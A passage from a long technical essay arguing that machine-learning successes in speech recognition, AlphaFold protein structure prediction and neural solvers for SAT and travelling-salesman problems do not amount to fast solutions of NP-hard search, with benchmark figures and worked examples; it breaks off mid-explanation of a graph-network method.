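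Searching more widely can even increase errors. In *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, also from 2020, Zhou, Schlüter and Ney widened the beam of an end-to-end recogniser from 64 to 5,000 candidates. The error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test rose from 12.2% to 35.3%. The network gave too much probability to short transcripts, and the narrow beam had hidden this fault by failing to find them. On a related set of recordings, the average transcript shrank from 17.5 words to 13.2, while the correct average was 17.8. The usual corrections for length helped at ordinary beam sizes, but at 5,000 they made transcripts too long. In one case, "glorious London" became a transcript that repeated "de l'oiseau" four times. The width of the beam stopped mattering only after the researchers changed how the system scored transcripts of different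 lengths. P = NP would provide an exact search for the highest-scoring transcript, but this would probably have made the recogniser worse if it still used the original scores.

Greedy decoding involves almost no search, so its success is further evidence that search was not the hard part. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) reports that it loses little accuracy, especially when a model is well trained and used in the conditions it was trained for. More training data narrows the gap. In *End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition* (2021), beam search with a separate language model cut word errors on adult speech by 17% relative to greedy decoding, but by less than 5% after a large increase in training data. Greedy decoding isn't always enough. *RASR2* (2023) reports that adding a word list and a language model lowered the error rate from 11.3% to 7.3%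 for a network that chooses each piece of its output without regard to the neighbouring pieces. But these additions mainly supply knowledge of which words exist and which tend to follow each other.

Learning replaced hard instances of the search problem with easy ones, by producing models whose most probable strings are easy to find. *RASR2* notes that end-to-end models concentrate their probability so strongly that they need less decoding effort. But the theorem is about finding the most probable string of a model that someone else supplies, and the networks offer no way to do that.

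### From Switchboard to 2026

The usual measure of accuracy in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. For many years the standard tests were Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, and CallHome, a harder set in which people talk to friends and family.

Zeyer and colleagues list systems trained on the same 300 hours of Switchboard speech. Without a language model, an end-to-end network of the type they used got 32.8% of words wrong on the Switchboard test in 2016, and theirs got 13.1% wrong in 2018. The best hybrid system on their list was still better, at 8.3%. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) had already reported a lower error rate on Switchboard, using more training data. Microsoft's system got 5.8% of words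 wrong on Switchboard and 11% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers.

A group at IBM doubted the human figures and ran its own transcription effort. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and "a distant dream" on CallHome. The gap on CallHome arose from a mismatch in training data, not from search. Nearly all the data resembled Switchboard, and recognisers coped worse than expert transcribers with a kind of conversation they had not been trained on.

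Error rates have fallen a lot since then. One of the first systems with published results on LibriSpeech, from 2015, had error rates of 5.51% on the easier test and 13.97% on the harder, noisier one. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (September 2026) gives 1.19% and 2.24%. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) keep a running comparison of 86 systems, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, which also covers less tidy speech, such as meetings and company earnings calls. In March 2026 its best average error rates were 5.42% for short English recordings, 7.32% for long ones and 2.67% across five other European languages. One network with an error rate of 7.40% transcribed an hour of short recordings in about 1.3 seconds, which leaves little time for an elaborate search.

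The Alibaba report attributes progress in speech recognition to data, model size and the use of large language models. According to the report, OpenAI's Whisper gained more than 20 percentage points when its training data grew from 3,000 hours to over 680,000. Alibaba trained its own system on tens of millions of hours.

Results vary much more outside familiar recordings. The same Alibaba system gets 3.66% of words wrong in Indonesian on Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, but 23.68% on another benchmark, GigaSpeechBench. In Thai, it gets 1.56% of characters wrong on Common Voice and 16.22% on GigaSpeechBench. Its average error rate across the seven Asian languages of GigaSpeechBench is 22.50%, the lowest of any system tested on all seven. Results also vary for regional speech. The system got 14.22% of characters wrong when rendering speech from Wenzhou, a Chinese city with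 a notoriously difficult dialect, in Mandarin, while two commercial rivals got about 65% wrong.

A search explanation fits these differences badly, because an Indonesian sentence has about as many possible transcripts on one benchmark as on the other. Rare words show the same thing within a single language. Koch and colleagues' recogniser got 58.8% of the rarest words wrong, counting as rarest those that together make up 1% of running text. Long recordings are more ambiguous, since length also adds to the search. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) describes an early end-to-end network that dropped words from long utterances, and attributes this to a shortage of long training examples. Widening the network's search beam beyond 16 brought no significant benefit on the test set as a whole.

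### Only people can supply the right answer

The dispute over parity also shows a difference between speech recognition and any problem in NP. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment against the formula, but there is no such check for a transcript of a conversation because, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, the only ground truth is what human transcribers wrote down. Microsoft measured its transcribers against other transcribers. On a similar set of calls, disagreement between people ranged from 4.1% when they worked extremely carefully to 9.6% when they worked quickly. A machine's 5.8% is within that range, so a difference of a tenth of a point from the human figure means very little.

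People also have to decide what counts as an error. The Open ASR Leaderboard removes fillers such as "um" before scoring. Alibaba's system can write down every hesitation or produce a cleaned-up version, depending on its instructions, and both can be correct transcripts of the same audio. Alibaba also scored one Chinese test against corrected references because some original labels did not match the audio. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) compares 37 models on Bambara, a language of Mali. It gives word and character errors equal weight in its ranking, but readers can change the weights, which can change the order.

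Finding the string $W$ that maximises $P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$ is an NP-hard search problem in general, but the highest-scoring string was only a guess at what a transcriber would write. Recognition improved when networks learned from more examples to guess better. Their success shows that a function from sound to text can be learned from data when there is enough of it, but not that anyone found a fast way to do the hard search, which recognisers had been avoiding since the 1970s.

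## Protein structure prediction: the NP-hard model and the task AlphaFold performs

Protein structure prediction seems to support the idea that learning can replace a fast search better than speech recognition does. Scientists had long described a protein's natural shape as the one with the lowest energy, and in 1998 theorists proved that finding that shape is NP-complete even in a drastically simplified model. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them. This success is evidence about NP-hard problems only if the network does the search that the theorists analysed.

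A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding a protein's string is now cheap, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take years.

### Levinthal's count

The figure of $10^{300}$ shapes in Hassabis's account of Levinthal's paradox goes back to a talk by the biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) considered a chain of 150 amino acids whose shape depends on 450 angles, each specified only to within a tenth of a radian, about six degrees. The usual textbook version has fewer shapes. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives each of 100 links three possible positions, which makes $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, shapes. A chain that tried $10^{13}$ of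 them every second would need about $10^{27}$ years to try them all. Karplus (1997) starts from $10^{70}$ shapes and arrives at $10^{52}$ years. The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about each link, but in every version trying all the shapes would take impossibly long, while many real proteins fold in well under a second.

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. He estimated that a chain can try at most about $10^8$ shapes before it settles, and suggested that neighbouring stretches quickly stick together and guide the rest of the folding.

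Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance is enough. In their model each link is either right or wrong and flips between the two at random, but being wrong costs some extra energy $U$. The average time until all $N$ links are right at once is roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{N k_0}, \qquad K = 2e^{-U/kT},$$

where $kT$ is the typical energy of random thermal motion and $k_0$ is the rate at which a right link goes wrong. Suppose a wrong link corrects itself a billion times a second, which makes $k_0$ equal to $K$ billion per second. For 100 links the formula gives these times:

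| Energy cost of a wrong link | Average time to fold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 kT | 380,000 years |
| 2 kT | 1 second |
| 3 kT | about a millionth of a second |

A penalty of two or three times the thermal energy (kT) is physically modest and removes the paradox for a chain of this length, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of links. A chain of 200 links needs almost 400 years at a penalty of 2 kT, but only about a hundredth of a second at 3 kT, so a real chain may never be long enough for the exponential growth to matter.

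The model also conveniently assumes that each link is biased toward its correct position whatever the other links are doing, so the chain can never get stuck in a good but wrong arrangement. Hard optimisation problems are hard because the choices interact, so this answer to the paradox is no evidence that every chain can fold quickly.

### Folding on a grid

Ken Dill's hydrophobic-polar (HP) model restores the interactions but simplifies almost everything else. It has two kinds of unit instead of twenty. H units are hydrophobic, meaning that they avoid water, and P units are polar and don't. The chain lies on a square grid, with consecutive units on neighbouring points and no two units on the same point. Two H units that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain form a contact, which lowers the energy by 1. The model's natural fold is the one with the lowest energy, and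 so the most contacts.

Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* uses the smallest interesting chain, HPPH, as its example. The chain has five possible shapes, not counting rotations and mirror images. The U shape brings the two ends together and has energy −1, while the other four have energy 0.

A chain of ten units, HPPHPPHPPH, is long enough to go wrong. Here are two of its folds, with the units numbered along the chain:

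| Best fold | | | | Trapped fold | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | P3 | | | P2 | P3 | |
| H1 | H4 | P5 | | H1 | H4 | P5 |
| H10 | H7 | P6 | | P8 | H7 | P6 |
| P9 | P8 | | | P9 | H10 | |

In the best fold the four H's form a square and make four contacts (1–4, 4–7, 7–10 and 10–1), so the energy is −4. No fold has lower energy, because units an even number of places apart on the chain can't be neighbours on a square grid, which rules out the only other pairs, 1–7 and 4–10. In the trapped fold, units 8 and 10 have changed places, leaving three contacts and an energy of −3. Moving any single unit breaks at least one contact, so a chain that moves only to lower energy stays there, as the soap film stays in the wrong arrangement.

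A computer can find the best fold of this chain by trying all 2,034 shapes. A chain of thirty units has nearly 800 billion shapes, which was about the limit for exhaustive enumeration in the 1990s.

The yes-or-no version of the problem is whether a given chain has a fold with at least $k$ contacts. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed fold by counting its contacts. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete on a two-dimensional grid in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998). Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had independently proved the same for a three-dimensional grid a few months earlier, in a proof also published in 1998.

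Crescenzi and colleagues start from another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a map has a route along its roads that visits every place exactly once. They turn each place into a large bundle of strings. Each string has a middle section made mostly of H's, between two far longer tails of P's. The best fold has the most contacts between H's, so it lays all the strings side by side, and their middle sections become the columns of one enormous square. The positions of the P's in each middle section encode the place it represents. Wherever two neighbouring columns have different letters in the same row, an H touches a P and the fold loses a possible contact between H's.

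The codes make these losses depend on the roads. On a map with ten places, the codes of two places differ in 35 positions if a road joins them and in 40 if not. Losses are therefore smallest when neighbouring bundles belong to places that share a road. If a fold's losses are low enough, reading its bundles from left to right gives a valid route. The rest of the proof joins all the strings into a single chain and shows that no other kind of fold can have such low losses unless a valid route exists.

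### What the proofs leave open about real proteins

The chains in this construction are far longer than real proteins, which have up to some thousands of amino acids. A map with ten places produces $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ strings, each with about $10^{65}$ P's at each end. The whole chain has roughly $4 \times 10^{81}$ units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the proof's construction, the length $N$ of the chain grows as the seventieth power of the number of places, $n$. Even if finding a route through $n$ places took $2^n$ steps, the proof would only show that folding takes about $2^{N^{1/70}}$ steps. That eventually outgrows every polynomial, but for a chain of a million units the exponent is about 1.2. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a quick, exact method for every HP chain that could fit inside a cell, though a different proof might give a stronger bound.

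The NP-hardness result also applies only to finding the best fold. Crescenzi and colleagues note that their proof for the flat grid implies little about approximation, and they cite a fast method from 1995 that comes within three-eighths of the optimum. Berger and Leighton's proof has stronger implications for approximation.

Crescenzi and colleagues regarded their result as a sharper form of Levinthal's paradox, reasoning that if even the simplest model is NP-complete, the detailed problem in three dimensions is presumably no easier. Their proof supports this inference less than it seems to, because it depends on being able to choose any sequence of H's and P's, and natural proteins are a small selection of the possible sequences, which evolution has filtered for reliable folding. A more realistic energy formula also behaves differently from a count of contacts, so its hardness would need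 its own proof.

Real protein chains may not even reach their lowest-energy shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that they do, and called this the thermodynamic hypothesis. Levinthal doubted it because of experiments on the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. After being unfolded, the enzyme refolded fastest at 37 °C and much more slowly above that, but once folded it was stable up to 90 °C. Some mutants refolded only below 37 °C and were then also stable up to 90 °C. He inferred that the final shape depends on the path the chain takes as it folds, and that it need only be a local energy minimum deep enough to be stable.

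Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, side with Anfinsen, at least for small proteins that dissolve in water. A given protein reaches the same structure whether a cell makes it, a chemist synthesises it or a laboratory unfolds it and lets it refold, which would be unexpected if the structure depended on the route. In computer simulations from 1994, model chains also reached their lowest-energy shape quickly, provided its energy was a few kilocalories per mole below that of other shapes. Levinthal's enzyme doesn't refute this view, because it shows that heat can block the way to a stable shape, but not that a still more stable shape exists.

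Ivankov and Finkelstein accept that the general problem is NP-hard, but argue that chains of up to about 500 amino acids can still fold in a reasonable time. In their account, a small patch of the chain takes on its final structure and then grows at the edge, roughly as an ice crystal grows in water, so the chain starts to gain stability before it has lost all its freedom to move. Their theory applies to chains with a large energy gap between the right structure and the wrong ones. There is no reason to expect such a gap in most possible sequences, and Levinthal thought that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would probably not need to have a unique fold.

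The dispute between Levinthal and Anfinsen hardly matters for structure prediction. If natural proteins reach a deep energy minimum well separated from the rest, they are special instances, and a theorem about all instances has little bearing on them. If they don't, a perfect search for the lowest energy would return the wrong structure.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper by John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, describes two older lines of research. One tried to simulate or approximate the physics, but it struggled even with medium-sized proteins because simulation takes too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody had accurate enough models of the forces. Only the first of these obstacles is about computing speed. The other line of research looked for clues in evolutionary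 history, and AlphaFold 2 mainly builds on that.

AlphaFold starts with the protein's amino-acid sequence and searches databases for versions of the same protein in other species. It lines up the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It can also look up measured structures of related proteins, called templates.

The table contains clues about which parts of the chain touch. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids in contact in the folded protein tend to vary together during evolution, even when far apart along the chain. Suppose position 12 carries a positive charge and position 47 a negative one, and the two attract. A mutation that makes position 12 negative weakens the protein, unless another mutation makes position 47 positive. If the two charges are always opposite across many species, the positions probably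 touch in the folded protein.

The clue is only reliable when there are many relatives. If every position is positive or negative with equal chance, two unrelated positions have opposite charges in all of eight relatives with probability $1/2^8$, or 1 in 256. A chain of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions, so about 78 pairs would show the perfect pattern by chance and be indistinguishable from true contacts. With thirty relatives, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.00002. Real relatives are not independent because they share ancestors, so the method requires more of them than this calculation suggests.

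A neural network called the Evoformer then updates two tables, the alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. Its layers use attention, which updates each entry with information from other entries, weighted in a way the network learned during training. The network uses the pair table to choose which columns of the alignment to compare, and uses the comparison to improve the pair table. The layers also compare pairs in triangles. If position 12 is close to 47 and 47 is close to 90, then 12 can't be far from 90, so the network can correct estimates that don't fit together.

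A second network, the structure module, turns the result into a three-dimensional model. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and repeatedly shifts and rotates all the pieces until they match the Evoformer's output. The program then feeds its own output back in and repeats the process three times, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of modelling methods.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it would match an experimental structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that DeepMind checked the score against 10,215 recently measured chains kept out of training, with about 2.8 million amino acids, and found it well calibrated.

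The network learns what is plausible entirely from training. The developers began with the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. They also used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict many more, with a confidence estimate for each, and added those predictions to the training examples. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis describes the aim as reverse-engineering the physical process "by learning from the output examples". He thinks the network has implicitly learned something about physics and chemistry.

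AlphaFold learns from the final structures of proteins but does not simulate how they fold. The three repetitions and the shifting pieces are steps in a calculation and need not resemble the steps by which a chain folds. *The structure of caseinolytic protease subunit ClpP2 reveals a functional model*, a study of a bacterial enzyme, describes the goal of AlphaFold's training as predicting the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Temperature is not among its inputs. Levinthal's mutant enzymes reach their final shape only when it is cool enough, and AlphaFold could predict that shape perfectly without showing that the chain fails to reach it at 40 °C.

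### Blind tests from 2020 to 2026

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. The organisers find laboratories about to finish measuring a structure and give contestants only the sequence. Contestants submit their models before the structure is public, and independent assessors compare the models with the measurements (CASP, 2026). Contestants therefore cannot tune their methods to the answers, though the methods can still benefit from similar structures already in the archive.

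The usual score, GDT, measures how closely the predicted chain matches the measured one when the two are laid over each other. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 87.5.

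AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020 by a wide margin. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations each group's score is above the average, added up over all the targets. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second-place group. These totals compare the groups but don't measure accuracy directly. Hassabis says that predictions become useful to experimenters at an average error of 1 Å, and that AlphaFold 2 reached this level after a decade of little progress in the field. CASP describes many of the models for single proteins as competitive with experiment.

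Later rounds confirmed the result for single proteins. CASP16, in 2024, drew 110 research groups and over 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no single-chain target whose overall fold the contestants had missed. They call predicting the folds of single domains, the sections of a protein that fold as a unit, "nearly solved". Sequences with parts cut off, irregular stretches, and changes of shape caused by a neighbouring chain remained difficult.

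AlphaFold 3 scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, in *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, which compares them on twelve single-chain targets from CASP16. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.825, DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server averaged 0.830, and the researchers' own installation of AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.838. Twelve targets are too few to conclude much from such small differences.

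The gap was larger between the models that the programs ranked first and the best models they produced. Picking the best of five candidates every time would have raised the researchers' AlphaFold 3 score from 0.838 to 0.870. Speech recognisers also often listed a better transcript than the one they chose. In both cases the program had already found a better answer but ranked another one higher, so a faster search would not have reduced that part of the error.

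Searching more helps with some targets. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 predicted complexes of several chains slightly better than methods built on AlphaFold 2, but this advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates. The AlphaFold 3 server outperformed AlphaFold 2 on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

CASP said the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau" and designed the next round around the remaining weaknesses. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in August 2026, after that round had started but before its results were out. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished the task it was built for.

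The CASP17 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes, in which an antibody or similar molecule binds its target. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel, and then evaluates the candidates to choose one. This approach is well suited to addressing the weaknesses of 2024, since it produces more varied candidates and puts effort into choosing among them. But the account comes from the supercomputing centre and gives rankings without scores, so it shows how the team did against its rivals but not whether the plateau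 has ended.

### Where resemblance runs out

AlphaFold's predictions still get worse when a protein has few relatives or the archive has few similar structures, even when the physics is no different.

CASP lists proteins from viruses and parasites among the difficult cases, along with others that have "shallow" alignments, meaning few usable relatives. We would expect this from the calculation with eight relatives. Such a chain may be short and may fold easily in a test tube, so the difficulty comes from the network having fewer clues rather than from the number of possible shapes.

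Antibodies are the clearest example because the body develops them to fit an invader it may never have met, so an antibody and its target share no long history in which matching mutations could build up. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, particularly those of antibodies with their targets. Each group predicted only about a quarter of these difficult complexes correctly.

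The same dependence shows up beyond proteins. In CASP16, deep-learning methods often placed small drug-like molecules on proteins less accurately than experiments do, especially where little related data was available. For RNA and DNA, they were usually no better than older methods, and according to CASP, both kinds of method "fail badly" when no related structure is known.

These results leave open how much physics the networks have learned. A sharper test is to alter the pocket where a small molecule binds, for example by replacing the amino acids that hold it, so that the molecule should no longer bind there. A program that had learned the forces would move the molecule elsewhere or become less confident, while one that relied on similar structures in the archive would leave the molecule where it sits in those structures. Ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish the two programs, because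 both would usually give the same answer for natural proteins.

AlphaFold also has trouble with single mutations, for a related reason. Changing one amino acid out of 300 leaves the list of related proteins almost unchanged, so the network receives nearly the same evidence as before. The predicted shape can therefore look much the same even when the mutation stops the protein from folding or changes its behaviour, as in Levinthal's enzyme. *MoDAFold*, a method for predicting the structure of mutant proteins, runs AlphaFold 2 on the normal and the mutated sequence. It then combines the predictions with molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms move and so restores the physics that AlphaFold bypassed.

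Some proteins switch between two folds. A typical training example pairs one sequence with one structure, and each run of the program returns one structure. Repeated runs may return different structures, but the program's confidence score, pLDDT, estimates agreement with an experimental structure and doesn't indicate how much time the protein spends in each fold. Under the thermodynamic hypothesis, the time spent in each fold depends on small differences in energy, which the network never has to calculate. CASP calls predicting such sets of shapes, or ensembles, a major expansion area, and CASP17 included proteins with two or more well-measured shapes.

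Other proteins have no stable shape. Hassabis says that about 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus are thought to be disordered, at least when they aren't interacting with something else. AlphaFold still predicts a structure for them, usually with a low confidence score. In its study of human proteins, DeepMind expected low scores on unstructured regions and on the linkers between domains. A low score may therefore mean either that the region has no fixed shape or that it has one and the network failed to predict it.

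The size of a catalogue of predictions does not reveal these differences. DeepMind's covers about 200 million proteins, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on an even larger open atlas made with a newer program, ESMFold2. Most of these entries have no measured structure to compare with, so their number shows how easy prediction has become but not how well the programs do on unusual proteins.

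### Which problem AlphaFold solved

*The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* considers whether Levinthal's paradox and the success of machine learning could together indicate that P = NP. It argues instead that real folding is probably not NP-complete, because chains fold along an energy landscape rather than trying shapes at random. The paper is right that P = NP doesn't follow, but the energy landscape isn't the reason. Every chain in the HP model has one too, including those constructed for the hardness proof. A landscape helps only if it leads the chain to the right shape, which depends on the sequence.

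AlphaFold's success does not imply that P = NP, because its task is to predict the structures of real proteins, not to find the lowest value of an energy formula. Assessors score its models by comparing them with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold could match every measurement in the archive and still be unable to find the best fold of an arbitrary HP chain. A program that found the best fold of every HP chain would also not predict the structure of any real protein.

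AlphaFold's running time supports the same conclusion. Its triangle comparisons cover every set of three positions, so a protein of $L$ amino acids requires on the order of $L^3$ comparisons, or 64 million for $L = 400$. The network repeats them a fixed number of times, so it always finishes in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can find the lowest-energy fold of every HP chain, however much training it has had. AlphaFold can still be accurate on natural proteins, because that doesn't require it to do well on artificial chains.

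AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structure that a laboratory would record for a single natural protein with enough known relatives. It uses two large stores of information. Its trained weights condense decades of measurements, and the collection of sequences it searches for each new protein contains the results of evolution's trial and error.

A recent benchmark suggests how much databases of sequences and structures contribute to prediction. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI agents that write and run code could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with the databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts. These agents are not AlphaFold, and a different program might need the databases less. But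 they are capable programmers that can draw on textbook physics, and this was not enough to make up for losing the databases.

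## Trained networks against hand-designed solvers on NP-hard problems

Speech recognition and protein structure prediction did not require a network to solve an NP-hard problem, so neither shows how well trained networks can solve one. A direct test needs tasks that are themselves NP-hard, such as satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. A program can score answers to these without human transcripts or laboratory measurements. The existing hand-designed methods are also stronger than those in the other two fields. Mathematicians have been improving travelling salesman methods since the 1950s, so outperforming a weak one is little evidence in a network's favour.

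### What a SAT solver learns

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what the guess forces, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Here is a small formula:

$$(\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor d) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot d \lor e) \land (\lnot c \lor \lnot d \lor \lnot e) \land (b \lor c \lor e)$$

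Suppose the solver guesses that $a$ is true, then $b$, then $c$.

1. Since $a$ and $c$ are true, the first clause holds only if $d$ is true.
2. Since $a$ and $d$ are true, the second clause holds only if $e$ is true.
3. Now $c$, $d$ and $e$ are all true, so the third clause fails.

This chain of deductions used $a$ and $c$ but not $b$, so no satisfying assignment can make both true. The solver adds the clause $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ and jumps back past the guess about $b$ to the point where only $a$ had a value. The new clause then forces $c$ to be false, and guessing that $e$ is true satisfies the formula.

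A simpler search would have kept the irrelevant guess about $b$, then could have reached the same contradiction again after changing that guess. With 30 irrelevant guesses between $a$ and $c$, it could reach that contradiction about a billion times.

The "learning" in CDCL is logical deduction, not machine learning. Each new clause follows from the formula, so it can't remove a solution, and it normally doesn't apply to the next formula. If the deductions end in a contradiction that depends on no guesses, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the list of learned clauses is a proof that another program can check.

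CDCL gives the right answer whichever variables it guesses, but bad guesses can make it very slow. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for choosing the next variable, which is to pick the one with the highest activity score, based mainly on recent contradictions. This is a rule of thumb, so a trained network might do better.

### Proving that a pub tour is the shortest

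Solving a travelling salesman problem means finding a good tour and proving that no shorter one exists. The University of Waterloo's *UK49687* explains how William Cook and three colleagues did both for 49,687 UK pubs, the tour that Fortnow cites. They looked for tours with LKH, Keld Helsgaun's program, which repeatedly swaps a few links in a tour to shorten it and also combines good tours. Four days after the team finished collecting walking distances, LKH had found six tours of 63,739,687 metres.

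The proof relies on linear programming. The program gives each link a fraction between 0 and 1, instead of deciding whether a tour uses it, and requires the fractions at each pub to add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Every real tour meets this requirement, so the smallest total length that meets it is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour, though usually one that is too low. The program then looks for a cutting plane, a further rule that all tours obey but the current fractions break, adds it, and solves the problem again.

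Imagine six cities that form two triangles with sides of one mile, facing each other ten miles apart. The fractions that give the shortest total go round each triangle separately, for six miles. But any tour has to cross the gap at least twice. Adding this rule raises the lower bound to 24 miles, from two crossings of ten miles and four links of one mile. There is a tour of exactly 24 miles, so no tour can be shorter, and there is no need to check the other 59.

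For the pubs, cutting planes raised the lower bound to 63,732,189 metres, which took about 50 years of computing time on a single processor core. That left a gap of 7.5 kilometres. To close it, the team used branch-and-bound, which divides the possible tours into groups. One group might contain every tour that goes directly between The Black Dog and The Duke of Cornwall in Weymouth, and another every tour that doesn't. The program adds cutting planes to each group and discards the group once its lower bound shows that it can't contain a shorter tour. After processing 557,271 groups, which took roughly 200 more years of computing time, the team had proved that LKH's tours were optimal.

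The team has since computed a provably shortest walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea, as reported in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*. The computation ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and the result is the largest solved instance based on a road map. Size is a poor guide to difficulty at this scale. A tour of more than 109,000 stars took 7.5 months of computing time, compared with 250 years for the pubs.

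Researchers mostly test learned solvers on much smaller instances, with 500 to 10,000 cities. Concorde, the program behind the pub proof, solves a 1,000-city instance in about ten minutes on a laptop, according to *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026). Researchers therefore know the shortest tour, or one close to it, and can report each solver's gap, the percentage by which its tour is longer than the shortest.

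### Four ways to use a network

Some networks build a solution step by step. Pointer networks, introduced in 2015, give each unvisited city a probability of coming next. The program picks one, then runs the network again. Developers can train such a network on solved instances or by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to short tours. The early results were weak. A comparison in *HyCO* (2026) gives a gap of 21% at 500 cities for the attention model of 2019 and 15.6% for its successor POMO. LEHD, a solver from 2023, reduced the gap to 1.64%.

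NeuroSAT, from 2019, represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. Each node has a list of numbers, which is updated over many rounds using the numbers of linked nodes. The original network was trained only on whether each formula was satisfiable, but researchers can often extract a satisfying assignment from the final numbers. When the network answers "unsatisfiable", it gives no proof.

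Diffusion models propose a whole solution at once. During training, developers hide or scramble parts of an optimal tour, and the network learns to restore them. For a new map, it starts with everything hidden and gives each possible link a probability. A short conventional program then adds the most likely links first, skipping any that would give a city three links or close the loop before it includes every city. The program usually then applies 2-opt, a simple search that swaps pairs of links when this shortens the tour. The quality of the final tour therefore depends partly on methods much older than the network.

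A network can also guide an exact solver, as Gasse and colleagues showed in 2019 for mixed-integer programming, where problems have linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* points out that people can often translate a new NP problem into this form, or into satisfiability, and give it to a top solver. Mixed-integer solvers use branch-and-bound, which requires choosing a variable to split on at each step. A rule called strong branching chooses well but slowly, because it tries out the candidates first. Gasse's network learned to imitate those choices in less time. A bad suggestion can slow the solver down, but it doesn't make the answer wrong.

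### A graph network against a greedy rule

An independent set in a graph is a group of nodes with no links between them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. Martin Schuetz and colleagues at Amazon proposed a neural method in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. The network gives each node $i$ a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower

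$$L = -\sum_i p_i + P\sum_{(i,j)\in E} p_i\,p_j,$$

where $E$ is the set of links and $P$ is the penalty for choosing two linked nodes. In a chain of three nodes with $P = 2$, choosing the two ends gives $-2$, while choosing all three gives $-3 + 4 = 1$. There is no training set. The method optimises a new set of weights for each graph, so it works more like a conventional optimiser than like a network that has learned from examples.

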